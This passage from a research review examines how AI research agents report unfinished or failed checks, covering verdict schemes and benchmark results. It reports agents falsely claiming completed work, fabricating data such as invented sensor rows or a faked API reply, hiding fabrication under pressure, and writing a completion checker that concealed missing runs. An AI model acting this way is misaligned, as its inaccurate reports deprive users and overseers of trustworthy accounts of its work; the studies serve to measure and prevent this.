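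A trend can appear halfway through, as in the classifier record, but an agent shouldn't report that early results support the claim while the interval still includes zero. Suppose instead that the difference at that point was 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.3. How to report the result then depends on why the agent stopped. If the money was always going to run out after 50 runs, this is an ordinary small experiment that gives the claim some support. If the agent stopped because it liked the results, the usual 5% false-positive rate no longer applies. An agent that tests a useless change halfway through and again at the end, stopping at the first significant result, will wrongly find an effect about 8% of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests, the figure is about 19%. In that case, the verdict should stay "undecided" unless the agent set a stricter threshold for early stopping before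 it began.

A refutation can come from a faulty test. One task in the same study required a particular version of a software package. The agent had used the right version, but the saved record was corrupted and repeated the output of an earlier command in place of the version number. The verifier searched for the number, didn't find it and declared the work refuted. When a stronger model took over the verifier's roles, it noticed the gap during its review and sent the check back. The revised check found other evidence of the version, and the work was verified. In the two-field scheme, the original check becomes "invalid" and the verdict goes back to "undecided". The verdict becomes "supported" only after the new check, because a bug in a test that went against a claim isn't evidence for the claim.

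A claim can also rest on another claim that nobody has checked. For example, OpenAI's solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers rested on two unconfirmed results. Even if experts had found no mistake in the solution itself, the right verdict at that point would have been "undecided", with a note that it becomes "supported" if both results hold. TPTP has a code for a similar situation, "Assumed", which gives the assumed status and the reason the real one is unknown.

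A modified version of Agent-as-a-Verifier's rule covers such cases. If a claim depends on an undecided claim, it is undecided too, unless it has separate evidence. If it depends on a refuted claim, it loses that argument's support and becomes undecided, not refuted. Even this rule overstates the support for long arguments. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A report should therefore state how many supported claims a conclusion relies on, as well as the status of the weakest one.

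### When verifiers don't vote

Many systems ask several verifiers about a claim and count the votes. Suppose there are three and two of them crash. One common kind of rule keeps a claim unless two verifiers refute it, and another rejects a claim unless two support it. When all three vote, the rules agree, because two votes one way are always a majority. With two votes missing, they give opposite answers:

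| The remaining verifier | Keep unless two refute | Reject unless two support | Count missing votes as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Kept | Rejected | Undecided |
| Refutes the claim | Kept | Rejected | Undecided |

When two of three verifiers crash, the remaining vote can't change the outcome under either rule. "Keep unless two refute" passes the claim even if the remaining verifier voted against it. "Reject unless two support" rejects the claim even if that verifier supported it, and a report that lists rejected claims as "refuted" will then present two crashes as evidence against the claim. Each rule gives the same result if all three verifiers crash.

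The system should fill in the missing votes every possible way and check whether the majority changes, much as best-worst bounds handle patients who drop out of a clinical trial. With n verifiers, including any that crashed, a claim is supported if more than n/2 vote for it, refuted if more than n/2 vote against it, and undecided otherwise. If one of three verifiers crashes and the other two agree, the missing vote can't change the result. If they disagree, the missing vote could decide it, so the system should rerun the crashed verifier.

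Even occasional crashes affect many claims in a large project. Suppose each of three verifiers crashes 10% of the time, independently of the others, and never makes a mistake when it finishes. At least two will crash on 2.8% of claims, so "keep unless two refute" would pass 2.8% of false claims, and "reject unless two support" would reject 2.8% of true ones. If all three verifiers run on the same server and crash together, both error rates rise to 10%.

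Voting suits matters of judgement, but if one verifier produces a counterexample that anyone can rerun, the claim is refuted even if the other verifiers vote to accept it.

### Do readers need a simple yes or no?

Readers often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to install a patch, but they can quickly make it from a four-way verdict. A company might install the patch only if the claim that it works is "supported", and a scientist might abandon an idea only if it is "refuted". If the verdict is only "no", the scientist can't tell whether the idea is wrong or the test never ran.

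A two-way report also needs a default for unfinished checks, and no default suits every use. Sauron's default works for most of its criteria but fails for those that describe bad behaviour.

People may not read nine entries for every claim, so the verdict should come first, with the rest available to anyone who wants it. TPTP similarly has dozens of codes in its full list but recommends a handful for everyday use, including "Theorem", "CounterSatisfiable", "Timeout", "GaveUp" and "Error". The verdict itself must include any uncertainty, because a reader in a hurry may never see a marker elsewhere.

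### Do more labels mean less agreement?

At first sight, people seem to agree less when there are more categories. Two people grading Sauron's criteria as met or unmet agreed 95% of the time. People agreed on roughly 80% of claims with FEVER's three labels and 71% with AVeriTeC's four. Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.68 for FEVER and 0.50 for AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC figure was 0.62 on a version of kappa that the paper prefers for unbalanced data.

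But the tasks differed in more than the number of labels. Sauron's graders had fixed criteria and a complete record of what the agent did. FEVER's annotators had to find their own evidence in Wikipedia. AVeriTeC's had to write their own questions about real-world claims and search the web for answers, which would probably lower agreement with any set of labels. None of these studies had the same people judge the same claims with two labels and then with four, so the effect of the labels alone is unknown.

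Merging labels can also hide a disagreement. Suppose two people judge 100 claims and agree that 60 are supported. One calls the remaining 40 refuted, and the other calls them undecided. They agree on all 100 claims if the only labels are "supported" and "not supported", but on only 60 if there are three labels. The lower figure is more useful because it shows that they have different standards for refutation.

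The execution status should cause little disagreement among raters, since the harness can usually take it from the log. Only "invalid" regularly needs someone's judgement. Raters will probably find it hardest to choose between "refuted" and "undecided", and a written rule can make that choice easier. For a measured effect, the confidence-interval rule described earlier would be enough.

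## How often do agents report unfinished work as confirmed?

Clear labels are useful only if agents fill them in truthfully, and they often don't. In the most direct test so far, half of the papers that research agents wrote claimed work the agents had never done. Other studies give figures from under 1% to over 80%, but most count something other than unfinished work.

Four problems are often counted in the same statistic. Suppose an agent plans ten training runs to test whether the new resizing routine made the image classifier less accurate.

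- It could invent results, by training nothing and making up ten accuracies.
- It could report planned work as done, by finishing six runs and writing that it finished ten.
- It could report a weak check as a strong one, by training once with each routine and calling the difference conclusive.
- It could draw a conclusion broader than the test, by using only outdoor photographs and reporting a result for all photographs.

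Researchers often call any of these overclaiming, or stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the work supports. But only reporting planned work as done always involves an unfinished check. Inventing results sometimes does, because an agent that can't finish a check may make up its output. When an agent exaggerates a weak check or generalises too far, it has finished the check but overstated what it showed.

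### Work that the agents never did

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. An author of each original paper, usually a current or former scientist at a US national laboratory, proposed a direction that nobody had published on and set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned the conditions into detailed grading criteria, and the scientists corrected them.

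The agents had little reason to leave work unfinished. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, including a rule that every number must trace to a log. They had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds or until the agent judged the paper complete.

GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent, then compared each paper with its code and logs. It graded each paper four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the paper met it in at least three gradings. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The model found false claims of completed work in 68 papers, descriptions that didn't match the code in 90, and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. Many papers had more than one of these problems.

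The number of unfinished or misreported checks varied a great deal between agents, each of which wrote 15 papers:

| Agent | Papers that failed the integrity check | Papers with false claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 11 |
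| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 12 |

The top three agents falsely claimed to have completed work in 7 of 45 papers (16%), and the other six did so in 61 of 90 (68%). The overall average of 50% therefore describes none of them well. The rate also seems to vary between models from the same company, since Claude Opus 5 made such claims in 11 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2.

The figure of 68 is the best available estimate of how often agents report unfinished work as done. The figure of 114 is much less informative because it covers every kind of misreporting, and a paper fails if it misses a single criterion. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the judge's published verdicts, the agents' papers failed 469 of 2,376 individual integrity criteria, or about 20%. Some of the failures it describes are small. One paper claimed ten random seeds (repeat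 runs with different random starting points) when the agent had run nine, and another claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Readers would still want to know about these discrepancies, but they are much less serious than reporting an experiment that never ran.

### A completion check that repeated the mistake

In one of the clearest cases, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. But the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out the four runs at setting 6.

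The agent then wrote a second program to check whether everything had finished. This program took its list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the original plan. It reported "41/41" runs complete with no missing outputs. That was true of the runs the launcher had scheduled, but if nothing else was missing, the correct count against the plan was 41 of 45. Later reviews didn't help because the agent kept relying on this checker.

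No run had crashed and no log contained an error. In the two-field scheme, the four missing checks should have had the status "never started", and the claims that depended on them should have had the verdict "undecided". A completion count can reveal such a gap only if its denominator is the number of planned checks.

Lee and colleagues also read the full records of 64 randomly chosen submissions. (They give the pool as 105 submissions, although nine agents with 15 papers each make 135.) They looked for three kinds of behaviour:

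| Behaviour | Submissions | Does it mean that the paper misleads? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a limited check as proof of a broader requirement, or ignoring contrary evidence | 58 (91%) | Often, if the paper repeats the conclusion |
| Noticing an unmet requirement and not fixing it | 34 (53%) | Not if the paper discloses it |
| Replacing required work with fewer or easier experiments | 21 (33%) | Not if the paper discloses it |

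The last column is an interpretation, not part of the audit. It matters because Lee and colleagues were testing whether agents could carry out a research plan, which is more demanding than reporting honestly. In one of their examples, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the existing one, both when fitted to the full data and on all three additional materials. It stopped improving the method and wrote a paper about these outcomes. This counts as a failure to persist, but it doesn't mislead a reader who learns that the objective was missed. The 91% figure also describes how agents checked their work along the way, not how often their reports were false.

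### Can the judge be trusted?

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that the ranking resulted from it favouring its own papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it also found the fewest integrity problems in those by OpenAI's agents.

The second judge was more lenient. It passed 12 of the 30 papers, including 7 of the 24 that the official judge had failed, while the official judge passed 6. If the same pattern held for all 135 papers, about 85 would fail the integrity check instead of 114. This is a crude estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that the problem is common under either judge and that the exact rate depends on the judge.

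Lee and colleagues found that their judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a paper had met its research goal. But those assessments were about scientific success, so they don't show whether the judge was right about claims of completed work.

Poor records could also have inflated the count of 68. The judge found that 128 of the 135 submissions lacked required files or records, such as training logs for each seed. If an agent did the work but didn't save the log, a judge may conclude it was never done. Agents were told to keep these records, so omitting them still broke the rules, but a missing log is weak evidence that a run never took place unless the harness would have logged the run automatically.

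### When the work is impossible

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents admit it when they can't honestly complete a task. It gave 33 such tasks to seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. One task asked for a maintenance plan based on a file of sensor readings, but the file contained only column headings.

Claude reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave average vibration and temperature figures, named four machines that didn't appear in the file, and wrote a maintenance schedule for them. In another task, Qwen needed to call an outside AI service but had no access key. It wrote a fake reply from the service, with an identification number and usage statistics, and based its report on that.

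The researchers classed 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) as misconduct. Including runs that were merely flawed, the figure is 34.2%. These averages cover 11 kinds of task, many of which have little to do with unfinished work. For example, no model misused test data in the tasks designed to tempt it to. In the categories for tool constraints, missing procedural steps and missing data, 19 of 63 runs (30%) were misconduct, about twice the overall rate.

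Yang and colleagues also tested whether instructions made the problem worse. They ran the three missing-data tasks three times with each model under two sets of instructions. One set forbade the agent to stop because of errors or missing data, and the other did not.

| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made up data | 36 of 63 (57%) | 35 of 63 (56%) |
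| Runs in which it made up data and didn't disclose it | 13 of 63 (21%) | 2 of 63 (3%) |

The pressure barely changed how often agents made up data, but it made them much less likely to admit it. Disclosure is a large improvement, because a reader who knows that the data are synthetic can ignore the results. But Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a problem in a limitations section and left the main findings and recommendations unchanged.

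The paper overstates this result. According to its abstract, all seven models made up data in the missing-data tasks, but its table of repeated runs shows that GPT-5.2 never did. Under pressure to finish, no model made up data in the electricity-demand task, where the file held a week of real measurements.

These rates apply directly to unfinished checks, since the agents had no way to finish. They show how often an agent hides a dead end once it reaches one, not how often agents reach dead ends in ordinary research. The sample is small, with three tasks in each category. The researchers did the labelling themselves and didn't measure how well labellers agreed.

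### When a run is cut off

Real requests are a better guide to ordinary use. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific agent, along with any attached files. In August 2026 they ran each request through nine models, for 1,602 runs in total. Three language models then judged every run from the agent's answer, a summary of its steps and the files it produced.

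The judges tagged overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments, more than any other fault. The rate was 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. As in *Into the Unknown*, general ability didn't fully explain the differences. Claude Opus 5 and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna had similar overall scores, but their overclaiming rates were 32.6% and 9.7%.

In 258 runs (16.1%), the transcript was truncated before the agent finished, mostly because the model filled its context window. None of these runs satisfied a majority of the judges. Judges were less likely to tag a run as overclaiming when they also tagged it as truncated (19%, compared with an average of 31.4%). One likely reason is that runs that stop abruptly often have no finished report in which to exaggerate.

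Judges tagged other runs as "premature completion", and in 38% of these assessments they also tagged overclaiming. These runs are more dangerous to readers than truncated ones, because the agent stopped on its own and could still write a confident conclusion.

These rates imply that about 3% of all assessments combined overclaiming with truncation, and about 5% combined it with premature completion. Together, these account for at most about 8% of assessments, or a quarter of the 31.4%. Overclaiming occurred more often with "shallow analysis", in about 12% of all assessments. The headline rate from *K-Bench* therefore mainly reflects exaggerated conclusions, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of unfinished work that agents report as confirmed.

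The rate also depends heavily on how many judges have to agree:

| Judges who tagged the run as overclaiming | Share of the 1,602 runs |
|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% |
| At least two | 26.9% |
| All three | 12.9% |

The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order but differed on how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22% of runs fully successful, while Qwen3.8 Max rated 49% that way. The judges' ratings differed especially often on scientific accuracy and honesty. No person scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate.

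Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs about 0.8 points out of 10 too generously, based on the other two judges' scores. But this can't explain its low overclaiming rate. Even if it had never tagged its own runs, the other two judges would have tagged them 9.6% of the time on average, still far below the rate for most models.

Everyone who wrote the study works for K-Dense, which sells the scientific agent that the requests came from. They tested other companies' models without K-Dense's tools, and a finding that those models overclaim could help K-Dense sell its agent. They disclose this conflict of interest and plan to release the scores but not the requests, which belong to users. Outsiders will therefore be able to check the arithmetic but not repeat the experiment.

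### Are the numbers invented?

Some studies check individual numbers instead of whole papers. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, *MLR-Bench* (2025), an early benchmark, found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. This well-known figure is useful as history, but it combines invented results with experiments that were invalid for other reasons, and the models are more than a year old.

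Some of the same researchers later built a tool that sorts such failures into finer categories. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Code examine 144 AI-generated papers and their code. It extracted 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results, and tried to confirm each by reading or running the code. It verified 50.0% of the claims, couldn't settle 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

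"Fabricated" here means any mismatch between the paper and the code or results, even a wrong formula or an ordinary bug. One reported success rate, 85.5%, was clearly invented: it came from a program that added random noise to 0.85. But by the study's breakdown of causes, only about 40% of the fabricated claims, or around 8% of all claims, involved made-up data or values that stood in for part of an experiment.

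The unsettled claims matter as much as the fabricated ones. The study included papers from a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author:

| Papers | Verified | Couldn't be settled | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the conference | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% |
| Rejected by the conference | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% |

The accepted papers' much lower fabrication rate in the last column doesn't show that they were more accurate, because two-thirds of the checks on them never reached a result. The tool also verified a smaller share of their claims. The true share of fabrications could be anywhere from 11.7% to 80.2% for the accepted papers, compared with 53.6% to 70.1% for the rejected papers.

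The tool produced few false positives. Human experts reviewed 144 fabrications the tool had flagged in 30 papers and confirmed 142. They didn't look for fabrications the tool had missed, but there were probably many. When the researchers used Codex instead of Claude Code on the same 30 papers, the tool produced more false positives but also found 270 fabrications that the experts confirmed. The overall rate of 21.2% may therefore be too low.

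FabScore is a good test of whether a paper's results match its code. It doesn't measure how often agents report unfinished checks as finished, because a completed experiment that used the wrong formula gets the same label as one that never ran.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked more closely at where wrong numbers come from. They examined papers from *Into the Unknown* with their checking program, and human annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of the numbers that were results and not settings or the like, 53 had no proper support. Only 6 of these were absent from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. In one paper, the agent attributed a fidelity of 0.9992 to its proposed method, but the number came from a baseline run.

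Even the 6 missing numbers may not have been invented, since an agent could have calculated a value without saving it. So in this sample, agents usually misreported real output. This differs from reporting unfinished work as confirmed, except when a substitute hides the missing result. For example, one paper reported the result of a single seed as the average of three, which could conceal two runs that never finished.

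A simple search for the number would miss most of these errors, because the number does appear somewhere in the files. The researchers' program therefore also compares the wording around each number with the labels in the files. It certified 85 numbers, and the annotators considered 78 of them properly supported. But they also considered 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers supported. Like an unfinished check, a missing certification doesn't show that a number is false, and treating it that way would have been wrong 63% of the time.

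### Weak evidence and broad conclusions

Some agents finish every run they report and still mislead the reader. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Owen for the research group Epoch AI, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. After Owen removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. All of these runs would be logged as finished, so a count of unfinished checks would miss the problem.

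Agents also draw conclusions that their tests can't support. In one task from *SciIntegrity-Bench*, a shop set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so higher sales led to more advertising even if the advertising had no effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted a possible way around this problem in a code comment, then dropped the idea. It reported that advertising earned a return of about 1,099%, although its completed calculation couldn't show what caused the sales.

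In another task, measurements of flame speed contained a sudden jump that contradicted basic physics. Kimi 2.5 Pro noticed the jump and presented it as evidence of two kinds of combustion, without considering a measurement error. Across the categories for confused causes, ignored anomalies and excessive certainty, 12 of 63 runs (19%) involved misconduct.

*Correct answer, wrong mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), a position paper, describes a related problem in which research agents defend general claims that their own data contradict. An agent can get the right answer in the cases it tested and still be wrong about why. More computing time wouldn't make its report accurate either, because the agent already has the evidence against its explanation. It needs to change the verdict to "refuted" or "conflicting", or narrow the claim to the cases its results support.

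## How often do agents reject a claim too soon?

An agent rejects a claim too soon when it calls the claim refuted, or drops it, without enough evidence against it, even if the claim is false. An agent that drops a false claim because a test crashed is right by luck, and the same habit will make it drop true claims too. Researchers can therefore count either unsupported rejections or rejections of true claims, and the two counts may differ a lot.

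Most of the evidence is individual cases. One exception is the fact-checker FIRE, which wrongly labeled many claims about nuclear states "refute", but under its rules a fruitless search can count as a refutation. A newer study measures how often language models judge a claim true or false when they could have declined to.

### Picking a side without the evidence for it

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models a claim with evidence and asked for one of four verdicts: "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". Xu calls it "directional overcommitment" when a model answers "supports" or "refutes" but the reference label is one of the other two. If the reference label is "conflicting", the error is a Cherry-pick Override, because the model was given evidence for both sides and reported only one. More searching may settle a claim that lacks evidence, but it won't help when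 the model already has evidence for both sides and leaves one out.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a caution about people with lung disease wearing N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

In the main test, four newer models judged 285 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset of real claims from the web. They received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a poor search can't explain their errors. The models also judged 250 claims from VitaminC-Mixed, in which Xu created conflicts by joining a passage that supports a claim to one that refutes it. The table shows how often each model answered "supports" or "refutes" when the reference label was "conflicting" or "insufficient".

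| Model | AVeriTeC, conflicting (150 claims) | AVeriTeC, insufficient (35) | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting (100) | VitaminC-Mixed, insufficient (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36% | 48% |

Xu's main results combine wrong "refutes" with wrong "supports", so these figures are upper limits on how often the models rejected a claim too soon. The "insufficient" columns are the closest match to an unfinished check, but the AVeriTeC column is based on very few claims. GPT-5.6 Terra's 8.6% is 3 claims out of 35, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%.

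The instructions made a large difference. Xu's prompt listed four situations that call for "conflicting", gave three worked examples and told the models not to label a mixed case "refutes". With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, the error rate on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims rose to 59–64% for all four models. They also used "conflicting" less often on claims with one-sided evidence, so the detailed prompt had not worked simply by making them call everything conflicting.

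A low error rate doesn't always mean good judgement. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest error rate on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims, but it also answered "conflicting" on 18% of the one-sided claims, more than any other model.

### Models that can see the conflict

A model might pick a side because it overlooked the other. To test this, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether some of the evidence supported the claim and some refuted it, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims it had got wrong (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45 (62%). On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, the models reported two sides only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively.

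The other two models did not meet a condition that Xu had set in advance. They recognised the conflict in little more than half of the cases where they had answered "conflicting", so the question was not a reliable test for them.

A model that finds a conflict when asked about it may not have noticed it when it gave its verdict. Xu's second experiment is more convincing because the models first listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with the list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of these its own list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33.

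Making the list reduced the errors for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 17 unjustified verdicts but also added 11 false "conflicting" labels.

Neither confidence scores nor voting solved the problem in the panel of older models. Its average confidence was 90% when it wrongly picked a side on a conflicting claim and 93% when it picked the right side on a one-sided claim, so the gap was too small to set a useful cut-off. In 13 of 27 such errors, two models outvoted a third that had declined to pick a side. Answering "conflicting" whenever any model did so would have cut the rate of these errors from 19% to 10%, but it would also have cut accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

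### How far to trust the reference labels

All of these rates depend on the reference labels being right. Many readers would accept "refutes" for the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, since the exception concerns a small group of people. Xu had two reviewers independently label 20 claims under the same written rules, and they agreed on only 10. One reviewer thought three claims should keep the label "conflicting" and the other thought two should, with no overlap. Another reading of the 20 claims found that nine were too vague to be true or false, often because they gave no date or used a word like "unfair" without a standard for it.

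Xu abandoned the full review after this trial and says that humans have not confirmed any of the study's rates. Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, but the disagreement is large enough that some of the "errors" may be defensible verdicts.

Another weakness of VitaminC-Mixed is that its passages come from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit, so some of the conflicts may just be updates. If the older version gives a film's earnings after one week and the newer version gives them after two, a model that uses the newer figure may be right.

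The hosting service can also affect a model's verdicts. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two services with the same prompt, the verdicts matched on only 78% of claims. The error rate on conflicting claims was 48% with one service and 39% with the other, although chance could explain that difference.

These models judged evidence other people had gathered. A research agent also produces its own evidence, and its experiments can go wrong in ways a fact-checker never encounters.

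### Why an experiment can wrongly find nothing

*The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary on two of the studies discussed below, lists four reasons why an experiment may show no improvement: the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, random noise hides the effect, or the other settings don't suit the idea. All four can look the same in the results. Early stopping is another possible reason.

| Cause | How an agent can detect it | Verdict on the idea |
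|---|---|---|
| The idea is wrong | Working code and a check with high power still show no effect | Refuted |
| The code has a bug | Run the code on a small problem with a known answer | Undecided, because the check is invalid |
| Noise hides the effect | Measure how much identical runs differ, then repeat the test often enough | Undecided, because the check is weak |
| The settings don't suit the idea | Try the idea again with other settings | Refuted for those settings only |
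| The check stopped early | Compare the log with the plan | Undecided, because the check is unfinished |

A disappointing result justifies rejecting an idea in general only if the result is poor because the idea doesn't work. An agent that always assumes this is the reason will reject some good ideas, and how many depends on how often it introduces bugs, runs weak tests or stops early.

### Good ideas lost to bugs and noise

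*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 long runs by agents using 18 models. The agents had to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They had no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days.

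The models came up with similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. According to Prime Intellect, the weaker ones dropped whole families of ideas after a single training run and treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalisation, a method that rescales the rows of a matrix, because of its own scaling bugs. The bugs made both checks invalid, so the claim that row normalisation helps should have stayed undecided.

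The rules made it hard to accept an idea by mistake. To claim a record, an agent had to train with its recipe eight times, each with a different random seed, and the average loss (the model's prediction error) had to fall about 0.0014 or more below the target of 3.28. A recipe that only just matched the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect describes no comparable test for rejecting an idea.

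Those figures also imply that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so a single run is a poor reason to drop a claim. Suppose a change really lowers the loss by 0.001. If an agent compares one run with the change and one without it, using different seeds, the change will look harmful about 29% of the time. With three runs of each, this falls to 17%, and with eight, to 6%.

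In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the slightly inflated estimate in its instructions. In 42 runs, it also found that the loss changes a little even when the seed stays the same, because the graphics processors don't repeat their calculations exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute by comparing two recipes on the same seed.

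The runs that measured the noise clustered near the top of the results. Measuring noise may not have caused the better results, since a stronger model may be more careful and also write better code. Individual rankings are also unreliable, because two runs by the same model in the same harness typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours.

Stronger models also returned to ideas that had failed. Claude Opus 5 retested a change to the β2 setting after other parts of its recipe had changed, and this time it set a new record. The first result may have been correct for the old recipe. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, so testing each one alone would have led it to reject both.

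A trace from Kimi K3 shows an agent fixing a bug before it rejects an idea. The agent tried SOAP, another method for adjusting a model's weights, and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for its usual method. It reproduced the problem on a small artificial task, then found and fixed the fault. The loss fell to 3.57, still far worse than with the usual method, and the agent dropped SOAP. Noise can't explain a gap that large, so the rejection was reasonable for that recipe.

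In a trace from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent lowered the priority of a different method after one version crashed in a simulation and two others never ran. Prime Intellect presents this as a sensible way to avoid an expensive experiment. It can be, because an agent can't test everything, but the agent should then record the method as "undecided" so that it or someone else knows the method is still worth trying.

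The report supports the conclusion that agents sometimes lose good ideas, and probably more often with weaker models, but it gives no count or rate.

### Training runs stopped on a misreading

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents write software to analyse videos of fruit flies. One task was to train a program to locate 21 points on a fly's body. An agent using GPT-5.4 planned 25 epochs, or passes through the training images, but stopped after the third because it thought progress had "plateaued". The average error at that point was 6.6 pixels.

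The agent then switched to another method, which had a higher error after one epoch (7.6 pixels). This time it noted that such methods sometimes need several epochs, and let the training continue. The error fell to 5.0 pixels by the third epoch and later to 4.2.

The switch may have been the right decision, since the second method was ahead after three epochs. But the agent had no good evidence that the first method had stopped improving, and gave it less time to improve than it gave the second. The check of the first method was unfinished, so nobody knows how well it would have done after 25 epochs.

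In four other cases, agents stopped training because they thought it had run 13 to 42 times longer than it had. One agent read a figure of 458 minutes as the time since the start, when only 11 minutes had passed. The figure was the total time used by all the processor cores. The agent started a new training run straight away, so it lost time but didn't reject an idea.

The study also provides something close to a rate of missed effects. The analysis was meant to test whether stimulating certain neurons with light changed how the flies walked. Across 12 attempts, the agents identified only 1 of 48 fly lines with significant effects. If those 48 lines really had an effect, four in each attempt, the agents' analysis had a power of only about 2%, so its null results were no evidence that the light had no effect.

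The agents missed effects mainly because earlier stages of their analyses were faulty, rather than because they stopped too soon. When Horstmann and colleagues gave the final statistical stage correct data in place of the agents' own measurements, the share of fly lines it got right rose from 47% to 93% for Claude Code and from 30% to 83% for Codex, so the statistics were mostly sound. An agent that checks only its last step could easily miss an earlier fault and report that the light has no effect.

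### From six failed ideas to "impossible"

Agents can also reject too much at once by treating a few failed attempts as evidence against every possible approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an example from a "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper, six days to work on it, $3,000 for its own computing and a separate allowance for experiments. The paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

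They did this with two papers, and the authors rejected both of the agent's versions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The lower score went to a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design a detector that uses signals from inside such a model to warn when the model becomes less accurate on new data.

The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining days on a paper saying so. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few unsuccessful signals to no useful signals at all "a huge leap". Six failures are weak evidence when nobody knows how many other signals there are to try. The agent made the same criticism in its own final review but left the conclusion in the paper. It still had 59% of the budget for its own computing, so lack of money wasn't the reason.

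Nguyen showed that the conclusion lacked support, but it may still be true. Nguyen had also spent months on the same question and knew that an AI had written the paper, which may have affected the score. But even someone outside the field can see that six tests don't show that something is impossible.

In the other project, on controlling the personalities of language models, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It stopped after five hours because the first method had shown some positive results. It never started checking the other two, so it had no evidence against them.

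Kirgis and colleagues looked for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more attractive, and found none. The agents had started with more marketable claims but gave them up for negative results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Other studies, by contrast, found many false claims of completed work. But a negative claim can be less cautious than the positive one it replaces. An agent that concludes "no detector can work" instead of "our detector didn't work" is making a much stronger claim than the one it gave up.

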